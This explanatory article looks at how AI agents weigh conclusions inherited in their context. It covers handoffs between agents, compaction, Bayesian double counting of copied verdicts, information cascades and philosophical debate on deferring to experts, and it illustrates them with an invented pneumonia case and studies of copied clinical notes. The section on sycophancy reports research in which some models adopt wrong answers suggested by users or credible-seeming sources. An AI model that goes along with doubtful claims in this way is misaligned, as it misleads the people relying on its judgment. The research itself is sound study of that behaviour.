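# Inherited conclusions: how much AI agents should defer to earlier judgments in their context

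## What is an inherited conclusion, and why is it a problem for an AI agent?

An inherited conclusion is a judgment already in an AI agent's context when the agent starts a piece of work, whether it came from a person, another agent, or the same model earlier on. Examples include a diagnosis in a patient's chart, another agent's answer to a sub-question, a score from an earlier review, and the model's own reply from ten turns ago. Many of these conclusions are right, and using them saves work. But an agent that relies on a wrong one repeats the error, while trusting none of them means having to redo all the earlier work.

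### The context window

An AI agent is a large language model, a program trained to continue text, that uses tools in a loop. It opens a file or runs a search, takes in the result, and chooses its next action. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the tokens it can draw on when it produces the next one, and the context window is the limit on how many fit. Current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Claude's developer, Anthropic.

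The model works only from its training and the input it receives, and it keeps no memory between calls. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application resends the earlier messages with the new one. OpenAI also lets developers send only a reference to the previous response, but it still bills them for all the earlier input tokens.

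Within a single call, too, a diagnosis on the first page of a patient's chart can affect anything the model writes afterwards, even if nobody asked about it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that language models use the transformer architecture, which relates every token in the context to every other, so n tokens give n² pairs. A chart of 10,000 tokens gives 100 million pairs.

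Inherited conclusions enter an agent's context in several ways. The agent may open a chart with a tool, which returns the notes as output. In a system with several agents, a sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. A stored memory is a note that the model wrote in one conversation and that the application inserts at the start of a later one. Finally, each of the model's replies becomes part of its input for the next turn. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) points out that when a model assesses the same patient repeatedly, its first assessment becomes material for its second, alongside the new measurements.

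All of this arrives as text in one sequence. Labels mark whether each message came from the user, a tool or the model, but the judgments inside a message may have come from somewhere else. For example, a medical chart that enters as tool output can hold a laboratory value next to a doctor's guess, or a paragraph that another AI system drafted last week.

### Three notes with one diagnosis

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman comes to an emergency department on Monday night, coughing and short of breath. The doctor on duty finds a temperature of 38.1 °C and crackling sounds over the right lung, sees a hazy patch low on the chest X-ray, and writes one line in the notes: "Pneumonia, start antibiotics." On Tuesday the ward doctor copies that line into a new note, and on Wednesday a third doctor copies it again. On Thursday the hospital asks an AI agent to review the case and advise whether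 to continue the antibiotics. The agent's context contains the three notes but not the X-ray.

When three notes in a patient's record give the same diagnosis and two are copies of the first, a reader can be sure of only one opinion, and treating the copies as further evidence would be double counting. The copies may still have some value, because copying notes forward is common in hospitals and a doctor might examine the patient, agree with the diagnosis and reuse the line to save typing. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the doctor did this or copied the diagnosis without checking it.

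A diagnosis of pneumonia is a conclusion. Doctors base it on evidence: signs and symptoms of respiratory infection, such as fever, a cough and abnormal sounds in the lung, together with a matching finding on an image, such as a patch on an X-ray. These criteria can have a specificity as low as 55%, according to *Comparing clinical assessments of pneumonia to bronchoalveolar lavage results*, so as many as 45 of every 100 patients without pneumonia could still meet them.

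*Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department* (Simon, Fuge and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study of 1,385 adults diagnosed with pneumonia in the emergency department of a German university hospital. At discharge, 663 still had that diagnosis and 722 had a different one, most often another lung condition (297 patients) or a heart condition (150). This rate of revision is unusually high. The hospital is a transplant centre, and the paper cites rates of about 12% in recent multicentre cohorts and about 30% in earlier single-centre studies. Even so, it recommends treating pneumonia as a working diagnosis in the emergency department.

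### What is lost when only the conclusion is passed on

A handoff is the point at which one clinician, agent or session passes unfinished work to the next. Among AI agents, the upstream agent passes the work on and the downstream agent receives it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) describes how an agent compresses what it has learned into a short text, and its successor continues from that text instead of from the experience itself. The receiver takes on responsibility along with the information, so it will act on whatever the text contains.

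If the text contains only a conclusion, the receiver can't tell whether the case for it was strong or weak. A doctor who thought pneumonia 95% likely and one who thought it 51% likely, against 49% for heart failure, would both write "pneumonia". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software agents, where a near-tie and a confident decision can produce identical output. The paper uses "confidence laundering" to mean that a fragile decision is passed on as a clean answer or a completed data field, and the downstream agent takes the tidy format as a sign of reliability.

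The alternatives to the conclusion are lost as well. Doctors call the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms the differential diagnosis. Kshatri (2026), in *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, warns that a ward team which receives a label without the reasoning "may inherit a conclusion rather than a differential diagnosis". In the invented case, none of the three notes mentions heart failure. The emergency doctor may never have thought of it, or she may have ruled it out without writing that down. Liu finds the same ambiguity in failed handoffs between agents, where the writer may never have understood the matter or may have understood it and left it out.

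Agents do not necessarily over-trust a bare conclusion. In experiments in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), removing the stated reason from the messages between agents cut the drift in their positions by nearly four fifths, while removing the numbers and keeping the reason cut it by about a third. A bare conclusion may therefore have too little influence when it is right, and the receiving agent still has no good way to check it.

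Software for agents often discards evidence by design. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the application can ask the model for a summary and replace the conversation with it. This is called compaction. A lighter version deletes only the raw results of old tool calls. Anthropic's engineers count this among the safest forms of compaction and ask why an agent would need to see a raw result again, but it might need the result to check a conclusion based on it. The model's own reasoning can also be discarded. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described a scheme in 2025 in which the software generally removed the model's earlier reasoning from later turns and kept the answers. OpenAI now lets developers carry reasoning forward on some models.

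Checking a conclusion properly requires re-derivation, which means reaching an answer again from the underlying evidence without using the inherited conclusion. Here the agent would open the X-ray, the temperature chart and the blood results and work out a diagnosis as if the notes contained none. This takes time and computation, and it can produce a wrong answer. If the first doctor correctly diagnosed pneumonia and treated it with antibiotics, the fever may have come down by Thursday, so that the latest measurements point away from pneumonia.

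Before relying on the three notes, the agent would need to know:

- who first made the diagnosis and when, and whether the two later doctors examined the patient or only copied the line;
- what evidence it rested on, and whether the agent can still open that evidence;
- how sure the first doctor was, and which other conditions remained possible;
- how the patient looked before treatment as well as after it;
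- which results were pending on Monday night, and who was responsible for reading them (a radiologist's report on the X-ray may have arrived on Tuesday);
- what a mistake would cost in each direction, since one error means needless antibiotics and the other means stopping treatment for a real infection.

The first two items are the conclusion's provenance, the record of where it came from. Much of the rest matches what Kshatri recommends emergency doctors tell a ward.

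### Deference, sycophancy and obedience

An agent defers when it lets an inherited conclusion influence its own answer, whether or not it has checked that conclusion. Deference differs from sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user in order to please them, because deference can have a good reason, such as the earlier judge having seen more of the evidence. It also differs from obedience, which concerns instructions. An agent follows or declines the instruction "continue the antibiotics" according to who has the authority to give it, but a diagnosis of pneumonia is true or false no matter who wrote it.

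Published definitions make similar distinctions. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) allows for appropriate updating, in which a model changes its response because of new evidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of a patient who changes her belief after a doctor's diagnosis, which nobody would call sycophantic. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a "chain of command" that assigns levels of authority to instructions.

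Flattery and deference to a claim in the context are harder to tell apart in a model's behavior. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models factual questions together with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models often followed the claim when it came from the user, but far more often when it came from an apparently credible source such as an expert or a reference work. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. Some apparent flattery is therefore probably deference to a claim in the context.

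Instructions can also contain conclusions. A request to write a discharge letter for "this pneumonia patient" includes a diagnosis that nobody has asked the agent to examine. Botas and colleagues measured how far a model's expressed belief moves with the user's, on a scale where 20 means the model's belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. All 18 models they tested went along with doubtful claims more readily when the prompt assigned a task than when it opened a conversation. Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in conversations and 19 on tasks, even though the researchers kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered.

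### Override and rescue

Researchers can measure how an inherited conclusion affects an agent by comparing the agent's answers with and without it. Each case then falls into one of four categories.

| | Right after seeing the conclusion | Wrong after seeing the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | Stays right | Override |
| **Wrong alone** | Rescue | Stays wrong |

Suppose the patient actually has heart failure. If an agent would have recognized this from the X-ray and blood results but answers "pneumonia" after reading the notes, that is an override. Now suppose she does have pneumonia and her fever has gone. If an agent would have advised stopping the antibiotics based on Thursday's measurements but continues them because of the notes, that is a rescue.

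Research on people who take advice from AI uses a similar scheme. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses four outcomes, based on whether the person's first decision was right and whether they then changed it. These outcomes apply only when the person and the AI disagree at first, while the table above also covers cases where they agree.

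An evaluation must count both overrides and rescues because they cancel in the total. With N cases, O overrides and R rescues, accuracy changes by (R − O)/N. In 1,000 cases, an agent with 5 of each and an agent with 150 of each both show no change, although the second has lost 150 answers that it would have got right. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. Their downstream agents had the evidence for each question and, in one condition, also a message from an upstream agent. The messages overrode 297 (11%) of the 2,667 answers that the agents could get right alone, yet accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

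Each rate also needs its own denominator. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) defines the harmful revision rate as the share of initially right answers that end up wrong, and the beneficial revision rate as the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. These correspond to override and rescue, but Qu and colleagues leave the model's first answer in the conversation, so it is itself an inherited conclusion when the model answers again. Gong and colleagues isolate the effect of the message more cleanly. They compare separate runs with the message hidden and shown, and count a question as solvable alone only if the agent gets it right in at least two of three runs.

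A single override does not prove bad judgment, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a change of mind by the support available at the time. Over many cases, the numbers of overrides and rescues together show how an agent treats earlier conclusions. An agent that ignores them all will have neither, while one that copies them all will have as many of both as the material allows. Shapira and colleagues found models near both extremes. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the answers that users suggested, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Half of those suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had at first got wrong.

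## How much weight does an earlier judgment deserve in principle?

The wide gap that Shapira and colleagues found between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't show which of them, if either, deferred by the right amount. How far an agent should move towards an earlier judgment depends on how reliable the judge is and what the agent already knows, both of which probability theory can express as numbers.

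### A verdict as evidence

An agent can treat a doctor's verdict like the result of a laboratory test. A positive result supports a diagnosis to the extent that it turns up more often in patients who have the disease than in patients who don't. The ratio of those two frequencies is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule combines it with what one believed before:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

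Suppose 20% of the patients who arrive with a cough and shortness of breath have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. The emergency doctor writes "pneumonia" for 80% of the patients who have it (a sensitivity of 0.8) and correctly rules it out for 90% of those who don't (a specificity of 0.9). A written diagnosis of pneumonia then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8. It multiplies the odds by 8, which makes them 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

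Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 arrivals, 200 have pneumonia, and the doctor diagnoses it in 160 of them. The doctor also diagnoses it in 80 of the 800 who don't have it. So 160 of the 240 diagnoses are right.

The starting odds matter as much as the doctor's skill. The same line in the notes would raise the probability of pneumonia to 14% if 2% of arrivals had it, and to 89% if half did.

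An agent seldom knows a doctor's sensitivity and specificity, but it can instead use a record of how often similar diagnoses proved correct. At the German hospital that Simon and colleagues studied, 48% of emergency diagnoses of pneumonia were still in place at discharge. Someone who reads such a diagnosis there, and knows nothing else about the patient, should start with a probability of pneumonia near 48%.

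### Double counting

If the agent in the invented case treats the three notes as independent verdicts, it multiplies the odds by 8 three times. The result is 1/4 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 128 to 1, a probability of 99.2%. But if the doctors on Tuesday and Wednesday only copied the line, they would have done so whether or not the patient had pneumonia. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the right figure is still 67%. Counting the copies as evidence cuts the apparent chance of a mistake from 33% to less than 1% without any new information about the patient.

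When a reader can't tell a copy from a second opinion, the right ratio is between 1 and 8. Suppose there is an even chance that Tuesday's doctor copied the line without looking. Otherwise she examined the patient herself, as accurately as the first doctor and independently of him. If the patient has pneumonia, the line reappears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If not, it reappears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The ratio is about 1.6, so Tuesday's note raises the probability of pneumonia from 67% to 77%. If the chance of blind copying is 90%, the note raises it only to 68%.

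Even two real examinations may not be fully independent. Two doctors reading the same blurred X-ray may make the same mistake, so the second reading deserves a ratio below 8. The same applies to AI models that tend to make the same errors.

### What a verdict adds to the evidence behind it

If an agent has all the evidence behind a verdict and can make full use of that evidence, it learns nothing more from the verdict, which only indicated what the evidence showed. For example, once the agent reads a thermometer itself, a nurse's report of a fever no longer matters. Statisticians say that the evidence "screens off" the verdict: P(H | E, V) = P(H | E), where H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence and V is the verdict.

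A verdict still adds something if the judge saw evidence that the agent can't see. Monday's doctor listened to the patient's lungs and watched her breathe, but only a few words of that reached the notes. A verdict also adds something if the judge is more skilled. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray informs a novice looking at the same image, because the novice can't get everything out of it. Even a reader as skilled as the judge can make a mistake that a second opinion might catch.

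Even a verdict that adds no information should do no harm. Decision theorists credit the statistician David Blackwell with the general result that a free signal can't lower the expected payoff of someone who uses it correctly, because they can always ignore it. In the example, an agent that knew only the 20% rate would do best to answer "no pneumonia" for everyone, and would be right for 800 of the 1,000 patients. If it followed the doctor's verdict, it would be right for 880.

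The result assumes an agent that knows how reliable the signal is and can ignore it. A language model may be unable to ignore text in its context, and for some models researchers have measured the point at which removing a message becomes better than showing it. The result also applies to only one decision-maker at a time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) confirms that an extra signal never hurts someone who decides alone, but shows that it can hurt a group whose members learn from one another.

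### Information cascades

A group can go wrong even when every member reasons perfectly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explain how. In the simplest version, people choose one after another between two options, one of which is right. Each person has a private signal that points to the right option two times in three. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a person follows her own signal.

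The first person has only her own signal and follows it. The second can infer that signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he follows his own. The first two choices therefore reveal both signals. Suppose both people chose option A. The third person has two signals for A and at most one against it, so she chooses A whatever her own signal is. Her choice reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth person is in the same position, as is the fifth, and the result is called an information cascade. If the first two choices differ, the two signals cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

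The chance that the first two people are both right is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases the process starts again, and a cascade eventually begins. A correct cascade is four times as likely as a wrong one, so the herd ends up wrong one time in five, however large it is. *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015) describes this version as a random walk that stops once one option leads by two.

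If the same people voted without seeing each other's choices, they would do far better. A majority of seven independent voters is right 83% of the time, which is more accurate than a herd of any length. A majority of 101 is wrong fewer than three times in 10,000. The herd has just as many signals but uses fewer than four on average, because everyone who joins after the cascade starts ignores her own signal.

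The number of agreeing verdicts an agent reads may mean very little. If each judge saw the earlier verdicts, fifty in agreement can carry no more information than the first two. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a little new public information can break such a consensus.

Each person in this model defers only as much as is best for herself, and the harm falls on the people who come later. In the original 1992 model, for example, a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. She loses nothing by this, since both options are equally likely to be right, but it hides her signal from everyone after her. When signals are right two times in three, 4/5 of cascades are correct if people follow their own signals in a tie, but only 5/7 are correct if they toss a coin. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues add that a slightly overconfident person, who always trusts her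 own signal in a tie, improves the decisions of those who follow.

A slightly better-informed first judge can make the outcome worse. If the first person's signals are right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%, the second person should follow the first even when his own signal disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The group is then right 68% of the time instead of about 80%. The survey mentions an old safeguard against this. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. By the same logic, when several AI agents answer in turn, the strongest should not answer first in view of the others.

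Passing on the signals themselves would solve the problem, because later people could add them all up and would eventually settle on the right option. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, proved that a group can also avoid wrong cascades if its members sometimes disregard the others and act on their private information alone. In the best policy, the person at position t does so with probability c/t, for a fixed constant c, so independent judgments become rarer but never stop. The chance of an error then shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

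### Should an expert's verdict replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have argued about how a non-expert should treat an expert's judgment. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, held that a legitimate authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons for acting. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the rule against being in a hurry. Linda Zagzebski extended this view, known as preemptionism, from action to belief. Zagzebski (2017) writes in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that if she judges someone more likely than she is to get a question right, that person's testimony "replaces my independent reasons for and against" the claim. She keeps those reasons and can still use them on questions outside the authority's scope.

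Its best-known defense is Raz's track-record argument. Suppose an expert is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a layperson on 70, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions, of which the expert gets 27 right and the layperson 7. If the layperson always follows the expert, she gets 90 right. If she goes with her own answer in a fifth of the disagreements, and can't tell which ones she has right, she can expect to get only 86. She therefore does worse if she gives the expert's answers extra weight but sometimes overrides them than if she always defers.

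Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that the argument doesn't establish replacement. A layperson who gives the expert's word so much weight that it always wins will get the same 90 right while keeping her own reasons. Lackey also proposes better policies than always following the expert, such as following the expert unless the verdict is highly doubtful. If the layperson can recognize 3 of the expert's mistakes as absurd, and never takes a correct verdict for an absurd one, she gets 93 right. To do that she needs her own background knowledge, which she would have to set aside under preemptionism.

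Zagzebski's answer to absurd verdicts is that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient is then just weighing the verdict against their other evidence. She also asks what a preemptionist should do when two authorities contradict each other, because choosing between them would mean weighing the evidence for each.

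Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a stronger argument for replacement, based on double counting. A pupil learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience supports the claim he denied, but Einstein had that experience too and took it into account. If she adds it to his verdict, she counts it twice and moves away from a judgment that already reflects all her evidence and more. The argument also explains why she shouldn't reject the verdict just because it sounds absurd to her.

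Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on reasons from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Even then, she can use evidence from outside the expert's field, such as disagreement from most other experts.

Critics doubt that the conditions hold as often as Grundmann believes. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without giving a reason. Bocheński complied, but nothing in the story suggests that the instructor had considered Bocheński's calculations. Jäger also reports the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's argument that an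 expert's word and a layperson's independent reason together support a belief better than the expert's word does alone.

The two sides disagree about how often an expert has all of one's evidence and has used it fully. When that is so, one's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 in the odds calculation once one knows the expert's exact degree of confidence. This is the screening-off rule in reverse, because the verdict makes the evidence redundant. But a bare verdict of "pneumonia" doesn't include a degree of confidence, and a clear patch on the X-ray makes it more likely that the doctor was confident, even if the doctor saw the same patch. Lackey's side therefore has the better case for bare verdicts. An agent should weigh such a verdict together with its own evidence, though an expert's verdict may count for a great deal.

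Lange (2025) similarly argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that a reliable AI system's output should add to a person's reasons, not replace them. The person should defer unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. The same conditions make sense for an AI agent that reads a human verdict. On Thursday, the agent has three days of temperature readings that the doctor could not have seen on Monday, which is enough to reopen the question.

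Relying on a verdict is also different from vouching for it. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague told her so. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey accepts that the oncologist may know it. But the oncologist can't answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey argues that an expert in that position shouldn't simply assert the diagnosis. An agent could likewise act on an inherited verdict and still report whose verdict it is.

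### When re-derivation is worth the cost

An agent that could open the X-ray and the blood results must decide whether to do so. Let p be the chance that the inherited verdict is wrong. Re-derivation repairs a wrong verdict with probability d and spoils a right one with probability f. An error causes a loss L, and the check costs c. Without the check, the expected loss is p·L. With it, the expected loss from errors is (p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·f)·L. The check pays if the difference between the two is greater than its cost:

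(p·d − (1 − p)·f)·L > c

Suppose re-derivation corrects 70% of wrong verdicts and overturns 5% of right ones, so d = 0.7 and f = 0.05. The table shows the expected results of checking 1,000 verdicts.

| Chance that the verdict is wrong | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts spoiled | Net change in right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (one diagnosis, counted once) | 233 | 33 | +200 |
| 10% | 70 | 45 | +25 |
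| 5% | 35 | 47.5 | −12.5 |
| 0.8% (the same diagnosis, counted three times) | 5 | 50 | −44 |

At p = 0.10, checking helps if an error is more than 40 times as bad as the effort of a check. At p = 0.05, checking does harm even if it takes no effort. An effortless check breaks even at p = f/(d + f), or about 6.7% with these numbers.

Double counting can therefore lead an agent to skip a check it needs. Counted once, the diagnosis has a 33% chance of being wrong, and re-deriving it is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than five times the effort of a check. An agent that also counts the copies puts that chance below 1% and concludes that checking would only do damage.

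The harm at p = 0.05 doesn't contradict Blackwell's result about free signals, because the rule assumes an agent that always adopts its second answer. On a yes-or-no question at p = 0.05, the check disagrees with the original verdict in 82.5 cases out of 1,000, and the verdict is wrong in only 35 of those, or 42%. An agent that knew this would keep the original verdict and lose only the effort spent on the check. At p = 0.10, the original verdict is wrong in 61% of disagreements, so the new answer is the better choice. A disagreement near the break-even point is a good reason to look for more evidence before choosing either answer.

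The two kinds of error may also differ in how harmful they are. If spoiling a correct verdict is twice as harmful as leaving a wrong one unrepaired, the check is no longer worthwhile at p = 0.10, because 0.07 − 2 × 0.045 is negative. The harm from an error should also include its later effects. In a cascade, a person who follows the crowd ignores the harm to those who come later, and an agent that considers only its own task will likewise check too seldom if other agents will build on its answer.

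### Influence and excessive deference

An informative verdict should influence the agent that reads it. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a referee who learns that another journal has rejected the paper under review. Because no referee can judge quality perfectly, this knowledge should make the second referee more inclined to reject it. A shift in a model's answers towards an earlier verdict therefore does not by itself show a fault in the model.

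An agent can reason correctly and still lose many right answers to overrides. An agent that knew only the 20% rate would answer "no pneumonia" for all 1,000 patients. Following the doctor would change 240 of those answers, with 160 rescues and 80 overrides. The 80 overrides are 10% of the answers the agent would have got right alone. Gong and colleagues measured a similar override rate, so that rate alone isn't enough to tell whether their agents deferred too much.

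To show excessive deference, an experiment has to compare a verdict's influence with the information it carries. A model clearly defers too much if its answer shifts because of a verdict it has been told is random, or because of a second note it has been told is a copy of the first. It also defers too much if its answer shifts further than the source's known reliability justifies, for example if it treats a diagnosis as certain when the diagnosis is only 67% likely to be right. If its answer shifts equally far for a reliable source and an unreliable one, it gives at least one of them the wrong weight. A model that ignores a verdict with a likelihood ratio of 8 defers too little.

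If researchers plant only wrong verdicts, any agent that gives them weight will lose accuracy, even one that is right to expect most verdicts to be correct. Such a test shows how much wrong verdicts influence the agent and how much damage they can do. To find out whether the agent defers too much, researchers must also plant correct verdicts and give the agent some way of knowing how often its source is right.

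## What happens when clinicians carry earlier conclusions forward?

A repeated diagnosis deserves more trust if the people who repeated it checked it first instead of just copying it. Doctors have copied text from earlier notes for at least a century, as Hirschtick (2012) points out in *Sloppy and Paste*, and electronic records have made copying much easier.

### Why clinicians copy notes

Copy-forward means reusing text from an earlier medical note in a new one. A doctor can select a passage, such as a test result or a paragraph of reasoning, and paste it into today's note. Some record systems can also load yesterday's entire note as a draft of today's. Everything in that draft stays unless the doctor changes it, so keeping an old conclusion takes less effort than revising it.

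For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), Corby, Ash and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and medical students at an academic health center in Oregon. One described the copying tools as "a survival mechanism". Notes have to satisfy insurers, regulators and lawyers as well as colleagues, and clinicians said they had to see more and more patients without getting more time to write.

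They also gave reasons besides haste. Ward staff change from shift to shift, and a carried-forward note gives the next clinician a complete account in a familiar layout. Pasting a radiologist's report verbatim avoids paraphrasing errors.

All of them knew that copying can introduce errors, and some admitted forgetting to update copied text. They were volunteers at one institution, but doctors elsewhere seem to share their mixed feelings. *A Prescription for Note Bloat* (Kahn, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which more than 70% of doctors thought copying led to inaccurate and outdated information, but 80% said they would keep doing it.

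### Copied errors in one intensive care unit

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 60,127 daily notes written between 2017 and 2022 in the medical intensive care unit of an academic hospital in Oregon. The hospital's record system logs the origin of every character. Over the six years, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% to 56%. The share that residents typed or dictated halved, from 18% to 9%, and automatic templates supplied the rest. The notes also became 21% longer. Senior doctors' notes were much shorter, and their copied share did not change.

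One of the doctors Corby and colleagues interviewed reported copying more when busy. But in the intensive care unit, a resident's workload on a given day was only very weakly correlated with the copied share of the notes (a correlation of 0.07). Residents there seem to have copied routinely, however busy they were.

One reviewer took 180 randomly selected resident notes from 2022 and excluded seven because the patient had left the unit that day. The software highlighted the copied text in the other 173 and masked the rest. The reviewer then compared the copied statements with laboratory results, radiology reports, medication records, consultants' advice and signed orders from the 24 hours before the resident finished the note. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the 173 notes (86%), an average of about three for each note reviewed.

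| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 (61%) | The patient had an active order for an antibiotic, but the plan left it out. |
| Commission | 143 (28%) | The note had the team withholding a drug that the patient was still receiving. |
| Out of date | 58 (11%) | The note reported a better oxygen reading and a plan to stop a heart drug. The reading had since fallen, and doctors had restarted the drug. |

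Most of the errors (450) were in the assessment and plan, the part of a note that holds the doctor's conclusions.

Only the out-of-date statements became more common as the copied share rose, and the correlation was weak, at 0.22. They also became slightly more common the longer a patient had been in the hospital, as one would expect, since a sentence that was true on Monday can be false by Wednesday if nobody edits it. Omissions and errors of commission had no such relationship with copying, so residents might have made just as many of them by typing. The study can't show whether they would have, because every note contained copied text and the reviewer didn't check the typed text.

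Errors can also enter a note when someone first writes it. In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared the conversations with the notes. The notes left out 28.3% of the important points and recorded another 4.1% incorrectly. One patient complained of nausea, but the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". A doctor who accurately copied that line the next day would have passed on the error.

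The intensive care figures come from one unit and one reviewer. The reviewer couldn't check some statements, such as what patients had said about their symptoms, so the true number of errors may be higher. Grattan and colleagues also didn't examine whether any of the errors affected a patient's care.

A widely quoted figure for harm comes from a 2013 study by Singh and colleagues of 190 diagnostic errors in primary care. Cheng, Wu and colleagues report in *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* that 7.4% of the notes behind those errors contained text copied from an earlier visit, and that copying mistakes contributed to the error in 35.7% of the cases with copied text. That is 14 notes and 5 errors, and the 5 errors are 2.6% of the 190. *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs*, a safety notice from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also gives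 the 2.6% figure.

Some later articles warning about careless copying misreported a percentage of 14 notes as a percentage of errors in general. Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, attributes more than 35% of the 190 errors to copying. Al Bahrani and Medhi (2023), in *Copy-Pasting in Patients' Electronic Medical Records (EMRs)*, put the share of errors at over 36%.

### Diagnostic momentum

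Diagnostic momentum occurs when clinicians become more certain of a tentative diagnosis as it passes between them, without new evidence. For example, a triage nurse might write "pneumonia?", the emergency doctor "probable pneumonia", and the ward doctor "pneumonia". Each doctor might reasonably assume that the previous clinician had grounds for the diagnosis. The treatment can then look like confirmation, because a patient taking antibiotics for pneumonia appears to have pneumonia.

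Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value or answer on a later judgment. It can happen within one person's thinking, while momentum needs a chain of people. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* gives triage labels and colleagues' first impressions as examples of anchors that can mislead, but adds that a well-founded anchor, such as the known frequency of a disease, can guide a doctor well.

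*A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* reports that reviewers found anchoring in 16 of 30 emergency cases and diagnostic momentum in 10. Anchoring tended to come first or second in the sequence of biases and momentum around fourth, which fits the idea that other clinicians adopt one person's early guess as the diagnosis. But all 30 cases were diagnostic failures, and reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may find bias more easily. Momentum may also be common in cases where the first guess was right.

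Hirschtick describes a false diagnosis that stayed in one man's record for most of a decade. The man, a 78-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes, came to an emergency department with new chest pain. The doctor saw "PE" listed under past medical history in his record. To an emergency doctor, PE means pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and someone who has had one is more likely to have another. After tests ruled out a heart problem, the doctor ordered a chest CT scan to look for a clot.

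When the doctor went to explain the scan, the patient said that he had never had a pulmonary embolism or taken blood thinners. The doctor then traced the entry back through several years of notes. In the earliest one, nearly a decade old, "PE" clearly stood for "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted the letters under the wrong heading, and other clinicians had then repeatedly carried them forward. The entry had also reached the problem list, the summary that doctors often read first.

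Nobody had made this diagnosis, so all those entries contained no evidence for it. A real embolism would normally have left other traces, such as a scan report or a prescription for a blood thinner, and any later clinician could have looked for them. Because the patient's memory did not come from the record, it exposed the mistake.

The patient was not harmed, and the hospital added a correction to the record: "This patient never had a pulmonary embolism." Hirschtick wonders whether the correction will last, since many entries list the embolism and only one refutes it. A clinician who copies from an older note could reintroduce the false history.

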